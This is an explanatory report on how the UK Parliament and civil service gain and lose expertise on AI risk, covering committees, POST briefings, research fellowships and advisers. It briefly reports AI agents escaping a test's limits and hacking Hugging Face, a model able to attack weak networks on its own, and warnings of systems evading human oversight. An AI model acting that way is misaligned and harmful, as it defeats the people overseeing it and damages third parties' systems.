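# How the UK Parliament and civil service keep or lose expertise on AI risk

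## Where is knowledge of AI risk supposed to sit in British government?

Knowledge of AI risk means understanding what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they might cause serious harm, and which measures people have tried or proposed. No single body in Britain is responsible for holding it. Within Westminster, the usual shorthand for Parliament and central government together, Parliament passes laws and questions the government, ministers decide policy, and civil servants advise ministers and carry out their decisions. Civil servants work in the government departments, collectively called Whitehall. Each group needs to know different things about AI risk, and its members stay in their posts for very different lengths of time from those in the other groups.

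### Who answers to whom

Parliament has two Houses. Voters elect the members of the House of Commons, called MPs, at general elections. Members of the House of Lords, called peers, are not elected, so they keep their seats when an election changes the membership of the Commons. The Prime Minister picks about 100 MPs and peers as ministers, according to Northern Bridge's introductory guide *Central government and the civil service*. The most senior ministers form the Cabinet. Ministers therefore belong to the same Parliament that is responsible for checking the government. Backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, do much of this checking.

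Civil servants are permanent and serve whichever party wins. In her lecture *Rewiring the state and the future civil service*, Antonia Romeo (2026), the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior official, traced the permanent service to an 1854 report by Northcote and Trevelyan, who wanted examinations and promotion on merit in place of patronage. They also wanted to put first appointments on a uniform footing. Romeo dates the generalist, an official valued for skill in government work rather than command of one subject, from that proposal. She also cited Carltona, a 1943 Court of Appeal case under which an official's decision is the minister's decision.

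Civil servants answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do or fail to do. Both Houses turned this convention into formal resolutions in 1997, and the Lords Constitution Committee re-examined it in a 2012 report, *The accountability of civil servants*. Margaret Hodge, who then chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told the Lords committee that the convention had become unreal. She said the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention began and now had 34,000. The committee upheld the convention. It reasoned that if a minister could tell MPs that somebody else had taken the decision, Parliament would learn nothing, and that no civil servant could stand in for the minister in a debate.

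The people who know most about a dangerous AI model may well be officials several grades below the minister, and they answer to the minister rather than to MPs. The main exception is that the permanent secretary at the head of a department reports to MPs on its spending, as the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains.

Parliament finds out what a department knows mainly through select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that take evidence on a subject and report to their House. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the Commons has one for each department. Each has up to 11 members and works for a whole Parliament, the period between two general elections. Lords committees cover subjects rather than departments. Peers reappoint some of them every session and set up others for a single inquiry lasting up to a year. The government commits to answering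 a committee's report within about two months.

Only backbenchers may sit on select committees, which exist partly so that members can stay with a subject, specialise in it and scrutinise the government more closely, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. A committee cannot compel a minister to attend and has no accepted way of enforcing a summons on anybody else. Commons committees also cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for an election. Members can get technical help from their own staff, from outside specialist advisers paid by the day, and from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a small office that briefs both Houses on research.

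From 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI and housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, in the week he became Prime Minister. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Other departments, chiefly those for business and for culture, took the rest of DSIT's work.

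The committees had to change with the departments. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) describes how the Commons science committee lost the department it shadowed and kept formal responsibility only for the Government Office for Science, while a Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took on the enlarged business department. AISI falls within neither committee's remit, but both have asked about it, since a committee may report on matters beyond its remit.

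Cabinet committees, the groups in which ministers take binding decisions, have been just as unsettled. In September Burnham cut their number from 12 to seven, and Research Agenda found that none of the seven had a specific brief for science or technology. Less than three months later he announced a new committee for AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

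### What Parliament needs the knowledge for

An MP needs to understand AI risk well enough to ask good questions and notice bad answers, but does not need to be able to test a model.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government made of it, what rules require anyone to report such incidents, how confident ministers were in developers' testing before release, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Anyone who had read about the incident in a newspaper could ask the first question, but asking the last requires knowing that British policy rests on voluntary commitments.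 To judge the minister's answer to it, Onwurah would need to know what the companies had promised and whether they had kept to it.

Working on bills takes different expertise, because the wording has to work in law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, AI and copyright dominated the last stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, when the two Houses passed the text back and forth until they agreed. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill covers any AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law, but an MP who wanted to improve that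 clause would have to work out whether anyone could show that a system met the definition before switching it on. The answer depends on the state of AI testing as much as on the drafting.

Developers told the business committee that they would not release unsafe models. In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the committee answered that companies apply different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. To find this weakness in the developers' assurance, the MPs needed to know what to question, but they did not need to measure anything.

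Whitehall officials need to know enough about AI risk to choose policies, run programmes and deal with developers. DSIT's officials did this work when it led on AI, and the Cabinet Office has now largely taken it over. AISI needs deeper knowledge. Speaking as a DSIT minister, Feryal Clark told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) that AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. In a government letter that year, *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister responsible instructed it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they come from. Such testing requires specialists with access to the models. Parliament can manage with much less depth, but it needs some knowledge from outside the government because it has to check what the government does.

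MPs can ask AISI for its views, but in two cases the government's side decided when they would hear from it. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The request fell in the middle of the reorganisation, which may explain some of the delay. In November, Burnham read MPs long passages from a letter in which AISI had warned him about the pace of AI, and he had the letter published.

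*Guardrails for Growth* proposes that ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the result. MPs would then have to judge the ministers' decision against the evidence, which they could hardly do if they had only the ministers' interpretation of it.

### What it means to keep knowledge

Retention is an institution's ability to keep using knowledge after the person who brought it has moved on. Turnover is the share of staff who leave a post, a team, a department or the whole civil service in a year. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* links frequent internal moves to a loss of "institutional memory", meaning the subject knowledge that people gain in a role. Turnover affects retention but does not determine it, since proper handovers can preserve much of a team's knowledge even if its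 members leave every two years. Even a team with no turnover for years can lose everything when its one expert retires.

When someone leaves, what they knew can survive through the people who stay, documents, routines and outside contacts. The people who stay hold the most knowledge, including things nobody writes down, such as which witness was evasive, but they can leave too. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that after DSIT was abolished, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Documents last much longer, but they are useful only if somebody reads them.

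A routine is something an institution does no matter who is in post. For example, the government's reply to a committee report is due within two months, even if every MP has forgotten the report. A reorganisation can quickly break a routine, though. Outside contacts are the academics, campaigners, company staff and former advisers who remember what an institution has forgotten. When the science committee examined the end of DSIT in September 2026, all six witnesses came from outside government, including the president of the Royal Society and a director at the Tony Blair Institute (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). These contacts have their own interests, and someone in the institution has to know whom to call.

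A Commons inquiry into the governance of AI shows how a document can outlast the ability to use it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then under Greg Clark, finished the inquiry in May 2024 with the last report of that Parliament and addressed its conclusions to whoever won the election. Members had heard suggestions that some developers were not letting AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, they called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish the developer's reasons.

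The report is still there for anyone to read. The MPs are another matter. Eight of them attended the session in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), held a week after the summit, to question Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in organising it. None of the eight appears among those present in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), when the committee questioned Clifford again, this time as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The only person on both lists is the witness. (A year later Onwurah was writing to Narayan about Clifford's new lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic, which she considered a clear conflict of interest with his post at ARIA.)

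Attendance lists are not full membership lists, and committee staff may have stayed on. Yet when Onwurah asked in 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, she did not bring up the 2024 refusals that no one had answered for, though that was an obvious next question. She may have known the old report and chosen to focus on the new incident. A newcomer can find the demand for names in a few minutes, but would have much more trouble finding out which companies the old members suspected and how far they trusted what they had heard.

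Losses like this matter more for AI than for subjects that are on the agenda every year, because attention to AI risk comes in waves. The Bletchley summit was one peak. By December 2025 critics were complaining that little had followed it, though more than 100 parliamentarians were pressing for stricter rules, as City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports. The second peak came in autumn 2026, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs, that AI had reached a "tipping point". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he also praised Narayan for raising everyone's understanding far above its level of a few months before. His compliment to the minister was also an admission of how much a new government had needed to learn, less than three years after Britain hosted the summit. Money and experts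 are easy to find at a peak, but people then take other jobs, and when the next peak arrives ministers and MPs may have only weeks to relearn the subject from whoever is ready to teach them.

The test for any of these arrangements is who holds the knowledge, for how long, and what is left afterwards. The two peaks were three years apart, which gives a rough idea of how long knowledge needs to last. An adviser who joins at one peak for a six-month inquiry will have left well before the next. What is left should be usable enough that someone who arrived last month could work from it to put the next question to a minister. Some knowledge can be lost without harm. A description of what AI models could do in 2023 was of little help by 2026, and an official who still relied on it would have misled people. A record of what the companies promised, which safeguards failed and whom to ask stays useful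 for much longer.

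## How much AI expertise can Parliament's science office hold?

POST, Parliament's science office, has 13 permanent staff to cover every scientific subject that might interest an MP or a peer. Its head, Oliver Bennett, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026) that they can take on any topic because the work does not require deep technical expertise inside the office. They find the experts, question them and write up the answers for readers with little time. POST is therefore a good place to ask who understands AI risk, but it doesn't aim to employ those people. The only position it arranges that is devoted to AI goes to an academic, part-time, for two years.

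### From donations to a permanent office

A group of MPs and peers founded POST in 1989, after members of both Houses had pressed for more research help for decades. Donations from outside Parliament paid for it at first, and after a decision in 2000 it became a permanent office funded by Parliament.

POST works for both Houses but is part of the Commons administration, alongside the House of Commons Library. The Library handles members' quicker requests, such as debate briefings and help with constituents' problems, while POST does slower work. POST's board is made up of MPs and peers, reflecting the balance of parties, and scientists nominated by the national academies. It meets about four times a year.

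Eight of the 13 staff work on research and three on connecting academics with Parliament. The research staff form four sections, one of which covers both digital and physical sciences. If the eight are spread evenly, that section has two people, who have to divide their time between AI and subjects such as satellites, quantum computing, mobile networks and electronic warfare, all of which POST has written about since the end of 2024.

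PhD students do much of the rest. About 30 a year come to POST for three months each. Together they provide about seven and a half years of work, almost as much as the eight permanent researchers can do in a year, so nearly half the labour behind POST's research comes from these short placements.

Members and committee staff can also ask POST questions in confidence, such as what evidence supports a briefing or who contributed to it. Committee staff use the service to plan inquiries and find witnesses. POST normally answers only questions about its recent publications because, according to Bennett, such a small team does not maintain the range of knowledge that a general enquiry service would need. Wider questions go to the Library, and if the Library cannot help, POST may offer to introduce the member to an outside expert. An MP who wanted to know whether a developer's safety test proved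 anything would therefore normally get an answer from POST only if it had recently published on the subject.

POST plans a database to record these questions and share what staff learn from them. This would help the office retain knowledge when staff change, since a colleague who joined in 2026 could see what members were worried about in 2024.

### How a POSTnote is made

POST's main product is the POSTnote, a short briefing on one topic. Outside experts review each POSTnote before publication. Each major briefing takes three to six months, and the office can produce roughly 30 a year.

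Members, POST's staff and the board can propose topics. Parliament's other research teams check the list for overlap with their own work and comment on how useful each proposal would be. POST then ranks the proposals by how much they would help members do their jobs, how timely they are, how much POST's method would add and whether the Libraries already cover the topic. Severity of harm is not a separate criterion, though a serious risk would presumably score well on usefulness. The board discusses the shortlist, and POST announces the projects on its website.

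POST then opens a public call for contributions, usually for six to eight weeks, and sends it to every higher education institution in the country. Before writing starts, it may therefore hear from AI researchers nobody in the office had met.

The writer is usually a PhD fellow working under a permanent member of staff. POST tells applicants that they will not choose their topic and that it is often in a field entirely new to them. A fellow with a doctorate in chemistry could write about AI. POST wants someone who can find experts and weigh what they say, which is a different skill from knowing the subject.

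The fellow has 13 weeks. They spend the first three settling the scope and reading, sometimes with a literature search that a librarian has already done. Between weeks two and five, they hold up to 15 interviews with academics, companies, campaigners, civil servants and parliamentarians. If they need to hear from more people, they group them into roundtables. A first draft is due by week eight, and its main text can be up to 3,600 words. A summary of 300 to 600 words has to make sense to a member who reads nothing else.

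Two colleagues from POST, the Library or a committee check the draft for balance and clarity. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, who have ten working days to respond. They include academics, people with opposing views, POST's board and the relevant government department or regulator. For a briefing on advanced AI, that department would now be the Cabinet Office, so its officials could comment on the draft before the MPs responsible for scrutinising their work had read it. POST asks reviewers to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus. In the last week, the head of POST and a professional editor review the briefing before publication.

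POSTnotes contain no conclusions or recommendations from POST. This allows members of every party to quote them, but it limits their use on AI risk, where experts disagree about how large the danger is. An MP can learn from a briefing who is on each side, but still has to decide whom to believe.

Under its *Editorial policy*, POST does not normally update its publications. *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience*, which POST published in June 2026, credits the government's code of practice on AI cyber security to DSIT, which ceased to exist the next month. In one place it also calls AISI by its former name, the AI Safety Institute, more than a year after the change. Neither detail would mislead readers for long, but an old account of what AI models can do might, because readers can't easily tell which sentences have gone out of date.

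POSTnotes do preserve some knowledge well. Each one has full references and names the main contributors who agree to be named, including people the fellow interviewed, so someone reading it three years later knows whom to call. It doesn't record what the fellow thought of those people, and once the fellow has left, the supervisor is the only person still at the office who might remember.

### What POST has published on AI

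The table lists POST's main publications about AI since 2023. It leaves out those only partly about AI, such as briefings on automated vehicles and police use of facial recognition.

| Date | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Explainer on AI | POSTbrief, a longer paper |
| January 2024 | *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* | POSTnote |
| 23 January 2024 | *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment*, with a glossary of AI terms | POSTnote |
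| 2 May 2024 | *How is artificial intelligence affecting society?* | Rapid response, a shorter briefing |
| 7 October 2024 | Four articles on AI: regulation and ethics, education and children, creative industries, the workforce | Horizon scan |
| 23 December 2025 | *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* | POSTnote |
| 8 June 2026 | *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience* | Rapid response |
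| 16 July 2026 | *Facial age estimation* | Rapid response |
| July to October 2026 | Briefing on children's use of screens and AI | POSTnote |

The first entries came out within months of the Bletchley summit. POST's *Digital technologies*, the running list of its work in the field, then has no POSTnote with AI in its title for 23 months, from January 2024 to December 2025. During that time the Commons science committee finished its inquiry into AI governance and an election replaced much of the House. POST did cover AI in its horizon scan of October 2024, for which it consulted hundreds of experts about the issues Parliament might face in the next five years. The scan was well timed for a new House, but its articles are introductions, and POST wrote its full POSTnotes on other subjects.

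None of the publications in the table is mainly about severe harm from advanced AI models. POST's 2023 explainer notes that experts disagree about whether, when and how future forms of AI could be achieved. *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)*, also from POST, covers privacy, intellectual property, disinformation, regulation and economic benefits. The closest any of them comes to discussing dangerous capabilities is two paragraphs in the cyber resilience briefing, which report AISI's finding, from April 2026, that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could attack small and weakly defended company networks on its own. POST passed that finding to members within about two months. That speed suggests that the rapid response suits this subject better than the POSTnote does.

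POST plans a fuller briefing on which new AI models companies and researchers are making, what those models will be able to do and how safe they will be. The office still listed the project as "future research" when *How could quantum computers undermine digital security?* came out in October 2026. MPs could have used the briefing that autumn, when AI risk was back at the top of the agenda.

The House of Lords Library had already briefed peers on loss of control. It wrote the briefing for a January 2026 debate in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government how it would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, after the head of MI5 had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. So Parliament's researchers can cover severe risks when a member presses the issue, especially through a scheduled debate. POST's slower process is supposed to produce deeper work that such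 briefings can draw on, but little such work existed on this subject.

Money-Kyrle and Harris (2025) wrote the employment briefing. Joe Murphy, a POST fellow, wrote the cyber resilience briefing with Varuna De Silva, then Parliament's lead researcher on AI, and Sarah Bunn, who heads Parliament's Science, Digital and Technology Hub. Of the three, only Bunn has a permanent post. The briefing lists Simon Brawley, who led the work for POST, as the contact for questions, so members don't need to find Murphy after his placement ends. Some fellows later return to research jobs in Parliament, which Bennett counts among the scheme's benefits.

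### People on fixed terms

PhD fellowships last 13 weeks full time, and outside bodies such as learned societies fund them. POST warns that security clearance usually takes six to twelve weeks and can take longer, so vetting may take as long as the fellowship itself. Most fellows write POSTnotes, but several a year go to the Libraries or to select committees. Bennett cites the Commons science committee's 2024 report on the governance of AI as an example of committee work that fellows have supported.

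Parliamentary Academic Fellowships are for university researchers later in their careers. An office in Parliament defines a project it wants academic help with, and the fellowship's length and hours depend on the project. One recent fellow studied the working environment for disabled MPs. The scheme could supply a specialist in AI risk for a few months if a team in Parliament asked for one.

Thematic Research Leads have a broader job. They suggest experts to committees, help plan inquiries, brief members and train staff. Each works for Parliament three days a week on one policy area and keeps a university post for the rest of the time. The scheme began as a pilot in 2023 with three leads, covering climate, international affairs and Parliament. The second group, in 2024, included a lead for AI. Loughborough University likened the role to that of a government department's chief scientific adviser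 and called it the only one of its kind in any parliament.

Parliament does not pay its thematic research leads' salaries. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research funding, pays 80 per cent of the cost and the lead's own university pays the rest, according to the guidance for the next round, UK Parliament's *2027 – 2029 Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* (2026). The total for two years should normally stay below £240,000. Parliament contributes supervision, training, a desk and computer equipment. POST stopped relying on donations long ago, but Parliament's only dedicated AI post still depends on outside money.

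UKRI also has a say in choosing the subjects, according to UK Parliament's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for the 2027–2029 Thematic Research Lead roles* (2026). This means a government-funded body helps decide where Parliament gets expert help in scrutinising the government. There is no sign that UKRI has abused this influence, and it has backed an AI post twice. A more ordinary risk for Parliament is that UKRI's budget or priorities could change. Subjects can be dropped. Climate had its own lead in the pilot, and Loughborough University's announcement named another for 2024, but climate is not among the seven subjects for 2027.

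### One AI lead, three days a week

Varuna De Silva became the first Thematic Research Lead for AI and digital technology in September 2024. He was then a reader in machine intelligence at Loughborough and has since become a professor. He researches systems in which several AI agents learn together, with uses ranging from drones to football tactics, and he had earlier designed imaging algorithms for industry. He had practical knowledge of machine learning but did not specialise in severe risk from frontier models, and the job did not require him to.

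Loughborough University's *Professor Varuna De Silva* lists his work in Parliament. He advised the science committee on low-energy computing and on ways to reduce phone theft, briefed the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on AI and copyright, wrote a paper on AI in financial services for the Treasury Committee, and trained staff on AI in criminal justice. He also gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a private briefing on frontier AI, covering surveillance, decisions made by algorithms, and accountability. That is an impressive range for three days a week, but it left frontier AI with only a share of one part-time post.

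Varuna De Silva's grant ran until September 2026. POST's page on him lists a briefing on quantum computing dated 8 October, shortly after that. He may have finished it before he left, or stayed on briefly to complete it. His successor is due to serve from 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2029, so unless somebody extended De Silva's term, the post is empty for about six months.

UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* names the members of each group so far and lists no stand-in. For subjects without a lead, UK Parliament refers researchers to specialists in the Libraries, select committee staff and POST's advisers. They are presumably covering AI in the meantime, on top of their existing work.

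The gap opened at a bad time, just as attention to AI risk was reaching its second peak. It was predictable, because recruitment takes ten and a half months from advertisement to first day. The call for applicants opened on 18 May 2026, and the timetable allowed for interviews in October and November, appointments in November and security clearance until February. Parliament would have had to advertise in 2025 to avoid a break. It could not easily have done so for AI alone, because UKRI's money is available only for a fixed period and all seven leads have to start together.

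Because the leads start together, they also leave together. De Silva could not spend a month introducing his successor to committee clerks, because in September 2026 Parliament had not yet chosen one. Anything he passed on had to go through his supervisor, his colleagues or the files.

The agreement that the 2027 leads must sign does not require handover notes or a meeting with a successor. A supervisor can still ask for a handover, since the supervisor and the lead agree the lead's tasks as they go along. The fellowship ends automatically on the last day unless the academic, the university and the House of Commons all agree to extend it, and any of them can end it sooner without notice. On leaving, the academic must return all documents that belong to Parliament, its members or the government, with any copies and extracts, and delete electronic versions. Confidentiality lasts indefinitely.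 De Silva signed up to an earlier round, whose terms may have differed.

Most of these clauses rightly protect secrets. An academic shouldn't take home a committee's draft report, for example. But the clauses also limit how much Parliament can draw on people's knowledge after they leave, because a former lead who no longer has the papers can only help from memory. A former lead who wants to write about what they learned must get the House's approval and give at least eight weeks' notice, or ten if the text draws on confidential material.

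Parliament does keep the written work. It owns everything a lead produces for its business, including unpublished briefings, and the staff De Silva trained still know what he taught them. Leads must also report the effects of their work for up to seven years afterwards, which at least keeps them in touch, though the purpose is to show that the scheme had an impact.

Applicants to be the next AI lead must be researchers below the rank of professor at a UK university or one of a few kinds of research institute. UK Parliament excludes people who work for government departments, public sector research establishments and charities, so staff at AISI would have to change jobs before applying, as would staff at AI companies. These exclusions make sense because Parliament has to question both the government and AI companies, but they also rule out most of the people who have tested unreleased models.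 Academics who have campaigned prominently for a particular AI policy may have a conflict of interest and would have to step away from the campaign. Many researchers in the field have taken public positions on the danger, so this requirement could deter some of the best-informed candidates.

Expertise is one of seven selection criteria, alongside qualities such as adaptability, teamwork and building rapport. Applicants need deep knowledge of one area within the portfolio and the ability to get up to speed on the rest. Since the portfolio is now "AI, digital and technology", the successor could be an authority on computer chips or online safety with only a general reader's knowledge of AI risk. Parliament expects leads to work in Westminster about three days a month and remotely otherwise, which opens the job to people outside London but leaves fewer chances for staff to learn who knows what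 through informal conversations in person.

### What short stays give and what they cost

The best argument for temporary academics is that AI knowledge goes out of date, and someone who spends two days a week in a laboratory has to keep up with the field. De Silva supervised eight researchers at Loughborough while advising committees. He took a two-year part-time post, but a permanent job in Parliament would probably not have attracted him or most other academics with a career to protect.

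Short stays also give POST more outside contacts, because each new fellow or lead brings in colleagues from another university. In the first half of 2025, POST helped members and staff reach outside expertise more than 200 times. Its eight permanent researchers could not produce 30 major briefings a year on their own. Experts also disagree sharply about AI, and turnover spreads influence over what members hear, whereas a specialist who held the AI post for 15 years would give them one person's view for all that time.

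Research on other parliaments supports part of this case. Bennett draws on a 2023 systematic review by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues of studies on how legislatures use research. They found that legislators use evidence to make decisions, think a subject through, gain a political advantage, and do other tasks such as building consensus and checking facts. Legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust whoever provides it. POST can offer them an impartial office inside Parliament. But getting to know a provider takes time, and a committee clerk who trusts POST as an institution may still hesitate to ring an academic who arrived last month, so this finding counts against quick turnover.

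The start of a placement is slow as well. Leads spend much of their early time on induction and meeting colleagues, and have to learn how a bill moves, what a clerk can ask for, and how to explain a technical point to an MP in two minutes. A researcher who needs three or four months for this has used up to a sixth of a two-year term, and the next one starts from the same point. PhD fellows avoid most of this delay because their supervisors supply the parliamentary knowledge and the writing guidance sets out what to produce. POST has made the fellows' work easy to repeat, but nobody has yet done the same for the AI lead's.

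The published evaluations are too old to show how much a departing lead leaves behind. POST's archive, *Reports and documents*, contains an evaluation from 2009, a two-volume study of the role of research in Parliament from 2017 and a report on POST's work and impact from 2018. It stops in 2019, four years before the first leads arrived. In its answers to applicants, Parliament calls the 2023–24 pilot a success but gives no figures.

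POST counts how often people use its work. Between January and July 2025 it found citations in 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings, and three members cited POST research in a single debate on AI in schools that July. POST had published its briefing on AI in education 18 months earlier. If the members were citing that briefing, it was still in use long after the fellow's 13 weeks were over. The count understates POST's reach because it misses private meetings and members who use a fact without naming its source. But it measures use of the documents, and most of what De Silva gave Parliament was advice.

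For example, De Silva briefed the Joint Committee on Human Rights on frontier AI. An MP who joined that committee in early 2027 could not look up what he had said, because committee papers are confidential until the committee publishes them. De Silva may not disclose it without permission and should have deleted Parliament's documents. The new AI lead will not have started. The MP's best hope is that a member of the committee's staff attended the briefing, took notes and still works there.

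## What do specialist advisers and committee staff know, and what remains when an inquiry ends?

Select committees get expert help from specialist advisers and permanent staff. They pay advisers by the day, often for a single inquiry, so an adviser who knows a great deal about AI risk will often be gone within a year. Permanent staff run the committee and research its subjects. They include clerks, who know parliamentary procedure, and committee specialists, whose nearest equivalents in the Lords are policy analysts. A clerk may work in Parliament for decades but could spend one year on AI and the next on fisheries.

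### How a committee appoints an adviser

The standing orders of the Commons, its written rules, let select committees appoint advisers to supply information that is "not readily available" or to "elucidate matters of complexity" within the committee's remit. Both purposes apply to AI risk, because an MP can't easily look up which warnings other researchers take seriously, and it takes an expert to explain why a model that behaves well in a test may not do so afterwards.

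Earlier versions of the rule, on record at UK Parliament, referred to "persons with technical knowledge". The House changed this to "specialist advisers" in 1983. In practice, advisers mostly explain policy and help members interpret evidence, according to the Commons health committee notice *Arrangements for recruitment of Specialist Advisers* (UK Parliament, 2010). They may do this for one inquiry or follow a policy issue for longer.

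Not every committee automatically has the power to appoint specialist advisers. In July 2023 the government had to put a motion to the House before the Liaison Committee could appoint them for an inquiry into strategic thinking in government. The Conservative backbencher Chope (2023) complained in *Chris Seeks Clarity On The Role And Remit Of The Liaison Committee* that the minister had moved the motion without explaining why.

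A Lords committee on home-based working advertised for an adviser in March 2025. Applicants had to describe their expertise and availability in no more than 250 words, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Lords Special Inquiry Home-Based Working Committee* (2025). The chair and staff would draw up a shortlist, which could include people who had not applied, and could hold informal interviews before the committee made the final choice. The adviser would work at most one day a week while the House was sitting, for £300 a day, and might recommend witnesses, brief members, help write questions, and comment on or contribute to the draft report. The committee had already published the questions it wanted the inquiry to answer, so the adviser would arrive too late to set them.

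In January 2026 the Commons culture committee sought advisers to help with the review of the BBC's charter. It wanted about four days a month for a year, with a possible extension, and offered a daily fee that depended on experience, according to a University of Portsmouth bulletin (2026). Applicants had to declare financial interests, active membership of a party or campaign group, and anything else that might reasonably seem to affect their advice. The committee publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The rule for Parliament's next AI research lead is stricter, since that person may have to step away from any campaign. A researcher who has publicly called for a halt to frontier AI could therefore find it easier to become an adviser than to take that post. Some advisers are unpaid. The same bulletin included an appeal for five volunteers to give the health committee's expert panel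 an hour or two a week for up to six months.

The clause in the standing orders sets no limit on how long an adviser can serve. In Hansard (2002), the official record of debates and answers, the MP Archy Kirkwood said on behalf of the commission that runs the Commons that advisers were contractors, not employees, and earned up to £150 a day. Their appointments typically lasted until the end of the Parliament in case the committee returned to the subject. The culture committee's 12-month term is shorter than the Parliament elected in 2024, which can last until 2029, and this suggests that committees now fit the appointment to the work. Longer appointments may be better, because they keep an expert available and an adviser paid by the day costs nothing between inquiries.

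### The staff who stay

Clerks can have very long careers. In the Study of Parliament Group's *Michael Ryle Memorial Lecture 2024* (2024), a clerk described more than 46 years in the job, under 12 successive heads of the profession. John Benger, one of those 12, told PoliticsHome's *Parliament's People* that many clerks spend their whole careers in the House service but move between a wide range of jobs in committees and procedural offices. According to Civil Service Careers' *Houses of Parliament*, graduate recruits to the Commons begin by spending two to four years in a variety of roles.

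The Lords also moves staff between roles. Its management paper *Staff mobility* (2010) proposed telling staff that managers could move them for business reasons, and encouraged heads of office to give people of the same grade different roles. More recently, the Lords advertised for a policy analyst who would have the chance to support several committees across a range of subjects.

Through all these moves, clerks keep their knowledge of how Parliament works, and some of it matters for AI risk. For example, parliamentary privilege protects evidence that a committee formally takes, so nobody can use it against the witness in court. Privilege doesn't cover informal meetings in the same way. An employee of an AI company who wanted to tell MPs about a hidden safety problem would need a clerk who understood the difference.

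Committee specialists are expected to know their committee's subject. In May 2026 the Commons health committee advertised for one at £43,614 to £50,374 a year, with most recruits starting at the bottom of the range. That is about £200 per working day before pension contributions. The House of Commons' advert, *Committee Specialist*, asked for detailed knowledge of health or social care policy and gave no end date for the job. The specialist would find witnesses, write briefings, advise members during hearings and draft reports. A specialist with equally detailed knowledge of AI could be very useful, but would probably have to cover many other subjects too, since most Commons committees shadow a whole department.

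In 1983 the Energy Committee had four staff. One of them recalls in the Hansard Society's *Select committees 40 years on* that much of the job was photocopying, stuffing envelopes and proofreading. Committees could manage only one inquiry at a time, and after the hearings the staff drafted the report by hand with the specialist advisers.

Specialists on the staff have since gained status. The Edinburgh political scientist Marc Geddes spent a year as an academic fellow with a Commons committee and interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials. He reports in *Good Evidence* (2023) that officials said specialists had once seen few prospects of promotion, but that this had partly changed. Some still thought the Commons favoured general over specialist knowledge. One called this a risk if staff could not weigh the claims of competing interests. Geddes warns that only a few officials commented on staffing.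 The worry seems well founded for AI, because developers know much more about their models than anyone questioning them.

### Who reads the evidence

Anyone can send a committee written evidence, but in practice the staff are the ones who read it. MPs told Geddes that they skimmed the submissions or picked out a few, and relied on staff briefings for the rest. He had invited 95 MPs, and those who agreed to an interview probably took committee work more seriously than those who didn't.

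Staff look first at who sent a submission, then at the sender's likely motives and how useful the material will be to members. They often lack the time to examine research methods. One official said she starts with organisations whose evidence has been good before when 150 submissions arrive and the chair wants an early hearing. She reads the rest if she has time. This is a sensible way to cope, but it favours established organisations. Staff could overlook a new AI safety group with important test results in favour of a trade association they have dealt with for years.

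For *The webs of belief around 'evidence' in legislatures* (2020), Geddes worked full-time for a Commons committee for 14 weeks, interviewed 46 members, chairs and officials, and drew on a focus group of eight parliamentary staff. He found that committees care more about political balance than about the quality of the evidence. One official recalled that when two members complained that an inquiry into charities was hearing from too many charities, staff brought in a right-wing think tank. A clerk in the focus group admitted that committees sometimes have to give equal weight to people who are simply wrong.

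Balance like this would guarantee that members hear both the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic and the view that this is science fiction, but it would not help them decide between the two.

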